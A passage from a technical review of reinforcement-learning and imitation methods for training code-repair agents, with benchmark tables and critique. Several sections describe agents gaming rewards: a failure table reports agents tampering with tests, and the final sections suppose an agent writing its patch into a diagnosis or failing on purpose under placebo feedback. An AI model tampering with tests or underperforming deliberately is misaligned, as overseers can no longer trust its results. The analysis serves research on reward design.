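Their matched-budget test also used only math problems. Each method produced 32 answers per problem and took a vote among them. Sampling 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and correcting each once raised it by 10.5. A random-feedback test wouldn't apply here because the model receives no feedback. An experimenter could instead show the model a different wrong program as its first attempt and check whether the second attempt still improved.

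*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for Moore Threads graphics chips, aims for the opposite balance. It argues that rewarding the final or best attempt would encourage weak first attempts that rely on later feedback, and that each extra round takes time to compile and run. It therefore ties the reward to the first attempt and uses later feedback mainly for exploration. In the three-attempt example above, halving the first attempt's success rate to 10% would lower overall success only from 71% to 68%, so an outcome reward does little to keep first attempts strong. But rewarding mainly the first attempt also weakens the training signal for learning from failure.

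### Training on recorded repairs

A method that takes less compute is to collect examples of corrected programs and train the model to imitate the corrections. Each example contains the task, the failed program, its feedback and a program that works.

Such an example doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the feedback. In a correction of `sum_to`, nearly all the tokens are the same as in the failed program, so the model can predict them by copying. It can use the task to predict the remaining change, from `n` to `n + 1`. The feedback improves the prediction only when the task and the failed program leave the right change unclear.

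The correct program often isn't a repair of the failed one. In one experiment, Gehring and colleagues collected 1.48 million failed programs and paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. These pairs teach a model to write a correct solution after a failure, whatever the failure was. An 8B repair model trained on them, working with a separate model that wrote the first program, raised success from 10.9% to 12.6%, short of RLEF's 16.0%.

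*Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis by van der Vleuten (2023), trained a small model with 770 million parameters partly on the model's own successful repairs. When a repair failed, the training example used the dataset's solution instead. One version received real feedback, such as the expected and actual outputs, while the other received only a message that the code was wrong, which makes it a placebo condition during training.

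Training on real feedback gave no advantage. On MBPP, one repair raised success from 18.4% to 19.9% for the model trained on real feedback, and from 17.5% to 20.3% for the model trained on the placebo. When the placebo-trained model received real feedback in testing, its success rose from 18.5% to 21.4%. With only three training runs per version, these differences are too small to rank the two models, but they are no evidence that the model trained on real feedback learned from its details.

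Van der Vleuten also compared repair with fresh attempts. The model trained on real feedback solved 18.1% of the tasks with one program plus one repair, and 19.7% with two independent programs. Repair mostly did worse at larger budgets too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model saw all three tests for each task and learned to write an `if` statement for each one, as in program D. Van der Vleuten then hid two of the tests.

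Recorded repairs also fix the mistakes in particular programs, and the trained model may make different ones. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and correct programs. It then repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of another model's failed programs, nearly as many as SCoRe (60.6%). But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, the share that were correct fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, a problem that testing only on another model's failures would have missed.

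In mathematics, they also added pairs in which both answers were correct, to discourage the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. The resulting model learned when a correction would look unnecessary, but it scored 55.0% on both attempts and corrected none of its wrong answers.

Developers now use recorded repairs on a much larger scale. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCoder-32B*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 million examples from fields such as chip design and graphics programming. Some contained a failed program, detailed feedback from compilers or simulators, and a successful repair. Yang and colleagues report that training on such records gives the model abilities that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide. But their main text compares models trained on different amounts of data, from 83 to 250 million tokens, rather than models trained with and without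 repairs.

On a set of chip designs with inserted bugs, InCoder-32B fixed 80.0%, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller general-purpose model, fixed 86.7%. Nearly all the reported rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of 30 programs, so this gap may be only two programs. Of InCoder's failures, 79% compiled but gave wrong results, so its main difficulty was getting the logic right.

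A developer could test what models learn from such records by training one on the original examples and another on the same examples with the feedback messages shuffled among failures. If both models then received real feedback on their own programs and the first repaired no more than the second, it would have learned what a correction looks like but not how to use feedback.

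## Can a reward pay for finding the fault?

Suppose an agent runs a failing test, opens four irrelevant files, finds a faulty loop, corrects it and then unnecessarily renames a variable. If the patch passes, an outcome reward makes all of these actions more likely. If a typo in the last edit breaks the program, the same reward makes them all less likely, including the search that found the loop. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced the result, and it gets harder as runs get longer. RLEF had to divide the credit among at most three programs, while a coding agent may take 50 steps and edit many lines.

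Several methods from 2026 reward something more specific than a passing test, such as the right location, the edited lines that mattered, or a step that changed the outcome. If such a reward went only to agents that had found the fault, training could teach diagnosis directly.

### Rewards for the right location

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A²AGENT*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to read a bug report, search the project and name the files, classes and functions that need to change. The agent has six search and reading tools, and it neither runs code nor writes a patch. Each turn before the final answer earns

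r_t = δ_file + δ_class + δ_function,

where each δ is the share of the locations in the reference patch that the agent comes across for the first time on that turn. If the patch changes two functions in one file, a search that turns up the file and one of the functions earns 1 for the file and 0.5 for the function. The final answer then earns

r_T = F1_file + F1_class + F1_function + DC.

F1 combines the precision and recall used earlier to score localization. If P is the set of locations the agent names and G is the set of correct locations, then F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|). DC, the discovery-commit reward, is the fraction of the correct locations the agent saw that it also named in its answer, averaged over the three levels. Kim and colleagues added DC because, for every method they compared, the agent had seen a correct location but left it out of its answer in more than 40% of failures.

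Training also compares each turn with turns from other runs on the same bug in which the agent had just taken the same one or two actions. A search therefore gets credit for doing better than the other actions the agent might have taken at that point. The method needs bug reports and reference patches but no tests. Kim and colleagues used 2,438 bugs from SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python issues, with eight runs per bug. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified:

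| Training | File F1 | Function F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's runs | 66.2 | 35.4 |
| One reward for the whole run | 67.5 | 34.3 |
| Turn rewards | 71.0 | 38.7 |
| Turn rewards and the comparison of turns | 71.7 | 39.6 |
| Turn rewards and DC | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| All three | 73.3 | 41.0 |

Turn rewards seem to produce most of the gain over the single-reward version. But that version also used a different training algorithm, GRPO, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

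An agent can earn some of this reward by naming too many places. Suppose it has narrowed a fault down to two functions in the same class, only one of which is in the reference patch. Naming both earns a function F1 of 2/3, while naming one earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With F1 alone, the agent should name a single function only if it is more than 67% sure of it. The DC reward raises that threshold to 75%, because it penalizes the agent for leaving out a correct function but not for including a wrong one.

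The results fit this incentive. The 8-billion-parameter A²Agent had higher function recall than CodeScout, an earlier localizer with 14 billion parameters (54.4% versus 40.3%), but lower precision (37.2% versus 43.7%). The ablation gives only F1, so it doesn't show whether the DC reward lowered precision. A²Agent doesn't seem to have searched indiscriminately, which turn rewards could also encourage because a longer list of results is more likely to contain a correct location. Its searches returned about 40% less output than those of the other methods.

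The reward also counts any location outside the developers' patch as wrong, which would include the function that SWE-agent changed in its working SymPy patch.

An agent can find the right location without knowing what is wrong there. Kim and colleagues passed the locations found by their 4-billion-parameter agent to a separate 30-billion-parameter repair model, which then solved 38.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.8% when it used locations from the best rival localizer. Given the exact locations from the reference patches, the same repair model solved 45.9%. Better locations helped, but more than half of the bugs required something beyond the right location.

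### File, function and line

Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, extended location rewards to single lines. C2C isn't a repair agent. It consists of three small neural networks that rank files, then the functions in the chosen file, then the lines in the chosen function. Each network earns 1.0 if the correct item is first in its ranking, 0.8 if it is second, and so on down to 0.2 for fifth place and less below that. The function network earns a reward only if the file is right, and the line network only if both the file and the function are right. The total is

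R = λ_file r_file + λ_function r_function + λ_line r_line,

where the constants λ set the weight of each level. The alternative is a final reward of 1 if all three choices are right and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is rare early in training. If the networks pick the right file one time in five, the right function one time in five and the right line one time in 20, they earn it once in 500 tries.

Garg and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on bug reports from Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, and from SWE-bench Verified. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct item, so a correct item in fifth place counts as 0.2.

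| Level | Elasticsearch, reward at each level | Elasticsearch, final reward | SWE-bench, reward at each level | SWE-bench, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.411 | 0.341 |
| Function | 0.545 | 0.522 | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| Line | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The zero in the last row is the most striking result, and Garg and colleagues conclude that rewards at each level are essential for learning to find lines on SWE-bench. The evidence is thin. The test set has only 40 issues, and the line score covers only cases in which the chosen function contained a faulty line. Half of those cases had the right line in the top ten. Two cases could produce both figures, if the line ranked fifth in one and was missing from the ranking in the other. In a separate evaluation where the researchers supplied the correct file, the networks trained with rewards at each level also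 scored zero for lines. The Elasticsearch results are more believable, but the gains are smaller, and that test set has only 33 issues.

C2C's networks can't raise their reward by naming more places, because each one ranks a fixed list and earns less the lower it ranks the right answer. The researchers also subtract 0.1 for wrong candidates ranked above the right one. But they made the task easier by adding the correct file to the list whenever the search had missed it. Because the reward depends only on position, a network can also earn it by learning which kinds of lines tend to contain bugs, without relating the line to the failure.

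### Dividing the reward among the edits

A reward can also go to parts of a patch without specifying where the patch should be. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *BOOSTAPR*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B first imitated patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed their tests, together with the reasoning behind them. The researchers then trained two smaller models to supply rewards. One gives the whole patch a score, s. The other gives a score s_ℓ to each unbroken run of edited lines, and these scores determine each run's share of the credit:

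w_ℓ = exp(s_ℓ/0.5) / Σ exp(s_j/0.5).

If a patch contains two such edits with scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 88% of the credit and the second gets 12%. The software multiplies each share by s and divides the result evenly among the tokens in that edit. It also subtracts a penalty if the patch is in the wrong format.

The training data for the line scores come from running patches on SWE-Gym bugs. When a patch passes, the software labels every edit in it as good. When a patch fails, the software labels edits as bad if they are in functions listed in the error message's call chain. This direct method produced 62% of the labels for failing patches, and cruder rules supplied the rest. In a manual check, people agreed with 41 of 50 labels from the direct method, but with only 32 of 50 from a rule that labeled whole functions as bad.

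These labels don't reward precise edits. If a patch corrects the loop in `sum_to` and also renames every variable, all of its edits are labeled good, though the target for the whole-patch score includes a penalty for long patches, which discourages some unnecessary changes. An error message can also point to the wrong edit, since a program may crash some distance from the mistake that caused it.

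The next table shows the share of bugs solved with different rewards.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference patch | 35.6% | 13.8% |
| Score for the whole patch | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Same score, spread evenly over all tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Divided among larger blocks of the patch | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Divided among statements | 40.3% | 22.1% |
| Divided among edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

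Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 23.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 14.9% of Defects4J. Nearly all of the gain on SWE-bench came from the whole-patch score, and dividing that score among lines added 2.4 points. In one of three training runs, dividing the score among lines gained 30 tasks and lost 18. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for this result, but the one-sided version of McNemar's test described earlier gives about 0.06. The gain on Defects4J was larger, even though the training data contained no Java.

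Similarity to the reference patch was the worst reward in the table. The researchers explain that 41% of their model's correct SWE-bench patches shared less than half of their tokens with the developers' patch, so a reward for resembling the reference would have penalised many of them.

Another finding gives some reason to doubt that this reward teaches diagnosis. The model that scores whole patches worked best when it was given only the patch. The repair model trained with that version of the scorer solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.4% when the scorer was also given the bug report and 38.9% when it was given the full context. Li and colleagues suggest that a scorer with more information learns which bugs are easy and gives high scores to any patch for them.

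A patch includes the deleted lines, some of the surrounding code and the file name, so the scorer's input includes part of the faulty program. The scorer may also recognise a bug from other patches in its training data, but it can't compare the edit with the reported failure. The score evidently helps a model learn to repair programs during reinforcement learning. But because the reward comes from this score and not from a new test run, the same patch would get the same reward whatever bug report came with it.

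### Replaying a run with one action changed

A few months later, several of the same researchers took a different approach in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether a step mattered by going back to it and doing something else.

Suppose an agent sees `sum_to(4)` fail, checks `sum_to(1)`, corrects the loop and submits a patch that passes the hidden tests. To judge the check of `sum_to(1)`, the software restores the project and the conversation to the moment before it and has the model choose a different action. This time the model adds `if n == 4: return 10` and submits the patch, which fails the hidden tests. The credit for the original step is the difference between the two results,

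A_t = R(original run) − R(replay) = 1 − 0 = 1.

If the replay had also passed, the credit would have been 0. If the original run had failed and the replay had passed, it would have been −1. The software replays at most four steps per run. Each remaining step gets the run's result minus the average result of eight runs on the same task. If three of the eight passed, each of these steps in a passing run gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

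One replay is a noisy measurement because the model makes new random choices after the changed step. Suppose the agent would succeed 60% of the time after checking `sum_to(1)` and 40% of the time after the alternative. The check's average credit is 0.2, but a single replay gives it a credit of 1 (36% of the time), 0 (48%) or −1 (16%). Training has to average out these errors over thousands of runs.

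The method needs tasks that have tests and an environment that the software can restore exactly. The researchers ran the reference patch for each task three times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results, which left 3,472. They also froze the versions of downloaded packages. They then trained Qwen3-14B on 24,000 runs, not counting the replays. The model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% when trained with an outcome reward alone.

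The replays raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. The outcome-only version reached 36.7% when it trained for as long on the same machine, so the extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. But in a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when the researchers quadrupled the computing time needed for replaying.

Replays can also improve training simply by finding more successful runs. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another version that kept a replay if it did better than the original run and then used ordinary outcome rewards. With 48 GPU-hours for each version, it solved 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for the version that used replays to assign credit and 33.3% for one without replays. Using replays to assign credit therefore seems to help beyond finding more successful runs.

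This reward tracks diagnosis more closely than a location reward does. The agent doesn't have to edit the same function as the developers, and a step that gathers useful information can earn credit even if it changes no code. But the reward also credits any other step that raises the chance of passing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent got full credit for reading a test file that revealed how precise a numerical answer had to be. Reading the file may have been good debugging, or it may only have told the agent what the test would accept. In another example, an edit got a credit of −1 because of a typo in an error message, although the rest of the run was sound.

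The failures that remained after training suggest that the agent didn't get better at finding faults. This table shows each kind of failure as a share of all SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Failure | Outcome reward | With replays |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the wrong file or function | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Broke something else | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Tampered with the tests | 4.3% | 3.9% |
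| Unclassified | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The agent left fewer fixes incomplete and broke less working code, but it edited the wrong place slightly more often. Part of the apparent improvement may come from failures that moved into the last row. The choice of steps to replay may explain why the agent did not get better at finding the fault. The software gives higher scores to steps where the model was uncertain, but at equal uncertainty it scores an edit 1.6 times as high as reading a file. A replay is therefore more likely to test how the agent changed the code than how it found the place to change.

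### Marking the step where a run went wrong

*FLARE* (2026) uses written diagnoses of the agent's own mistakes. For each failed run, a system called RADAR works backwards from the failed tests and the differences between patches to the earliest step that the evidence supports as the source of the failure. It labels that step, and the later steps that carried the error forward, with a risk level, an error type and an explanation. RADAR also inserts errors into successful runs, continues from each error several times, and calls the error critical if the agent rarely recovers.

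The researchers then use these labels to train a model with 4 billion parameters to diagnose steps while an agent is working. The model won't have the reference patch or the final result, so they rewrite each explanation to use only evidence from that step or earlier, and use a filter to check for leaks.

During reinforcement learning, the diagnoses become rewards:

safe step: r_t = ω·p·a

risky step: r_t = −ω·e·p·a·c.

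Here, ω measures how far the success or failure rate for that risk level exceeds the average, and e measures how much that type of error lowers the chance of success. The factor a reduces the weight of actions the agent repeats often, c increases the penalty when the same type of error recurs, and p gives later steps more weight. The reward for a run is the average of its step rewards, plus 1 if the patch passes.

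Although the diagnoses concern single steps, every token in the run receives the same credit. Training can favour a careful failed run over a careless one, but the model gets no information about which step to change. The factor p also works against the purpose of tracing errors to their source, because it gives earlier steps less weight. For step t of T, p is (1 + log t)/(1 + log T), so with natural logarithms the first step of a 50-step run has only a fifth of the weight of the last. An early mistake can therefore reduce the reward less than its later consequences do. And because the step rewards are averaged, an agent could dilute a bad step by adding harmless ones, if it varied them enough to avoid the repetition penalty.

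With these rewards, the average pass rate on four software engineering benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 41.2%, and the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.4% to 60.2%. The paper reports single scores, without a range over repeated training runs. Its ablations remove parts of the reward when the reward is used to rank recorded runs or select them for imitation, but not during reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether identifying the root error contributed to the gain.

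A test without further training gives better evidence that the diagnoses contain useful information. The researchers took tasks that four large models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, had failed once. One new attempt from the beginning solved 7.8% of them. Restarting from the first high-risk step without a diagnosis solved 0.5%. Restarting from the step RADAR identified as the cause of the failure, with its diagnosis, solved 10.9%. A run with live diagnoses from the 4-billion-parameter model solved 14.1%.

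The 0.5% figure suggests that these larger models also had trouble escaping from a failed attempt still in their history. The comparison with 10.9% is harder to interpret, because the two restarts could begin at different steps and RADAR's diagnosis could use the reference patch. The live diagnoses could not use that patch, but the study did not test diagnoses from other failures, so some of their benefit may come from general advice.

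### Rewards that depend on the diagnosis

None of these five methods directly rewards edit precision. Developers could reward it using programs with known bugs, which software can generate in large numbers. That would discourage the unnecessary changes that BoostAPR labels as good, but it would still reward lucky edits.

None of them rewards a diagnosis for helping a second model fix the bug, either. A²Agent passes the locations it finds to a separate repair model, but only for evaluation. A training reward could be the second model's success rate with the agent's diagnosis minus its success rate with a mismatched one. The agent would get no reward for advice that helps with any bug, and it would still get credit for a correct diagnosis that leads to a different fix from the developers'. It could cheat by writing the whole patch into its diagnosis, so the rules would have to exclude code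 and detailed instructions. Calculating each reward would also require many repair attempts, since a single success or failure is weak evidence of either rate.

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives any of these five trained systems mismatched feedback. C2C, A²Agent and BoostAPR work from a bug report and don't retry after a failed test, so the experiment would not apply to them in its usual form. But the agents trained with replays run tests as they work. Researchers could replace the output of those tests with output from another failure, as Gehring and colleagues did with RLEF, and compare the effect before and after training.

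The replay method could turn this test into a reward. After a test fails, the software could save the agent's state and continue from it twice, once with the real message and once with a placebo. The difference in success would measure how much the agent gained from the facts in the message. But an agent could increase that difference by failing on purpose whenever it saw the placebo. Using a frozen copy of the original model for the placebo runs would remove this incentive, but the trained model could then also earn the reward just by becoming a better programmer.
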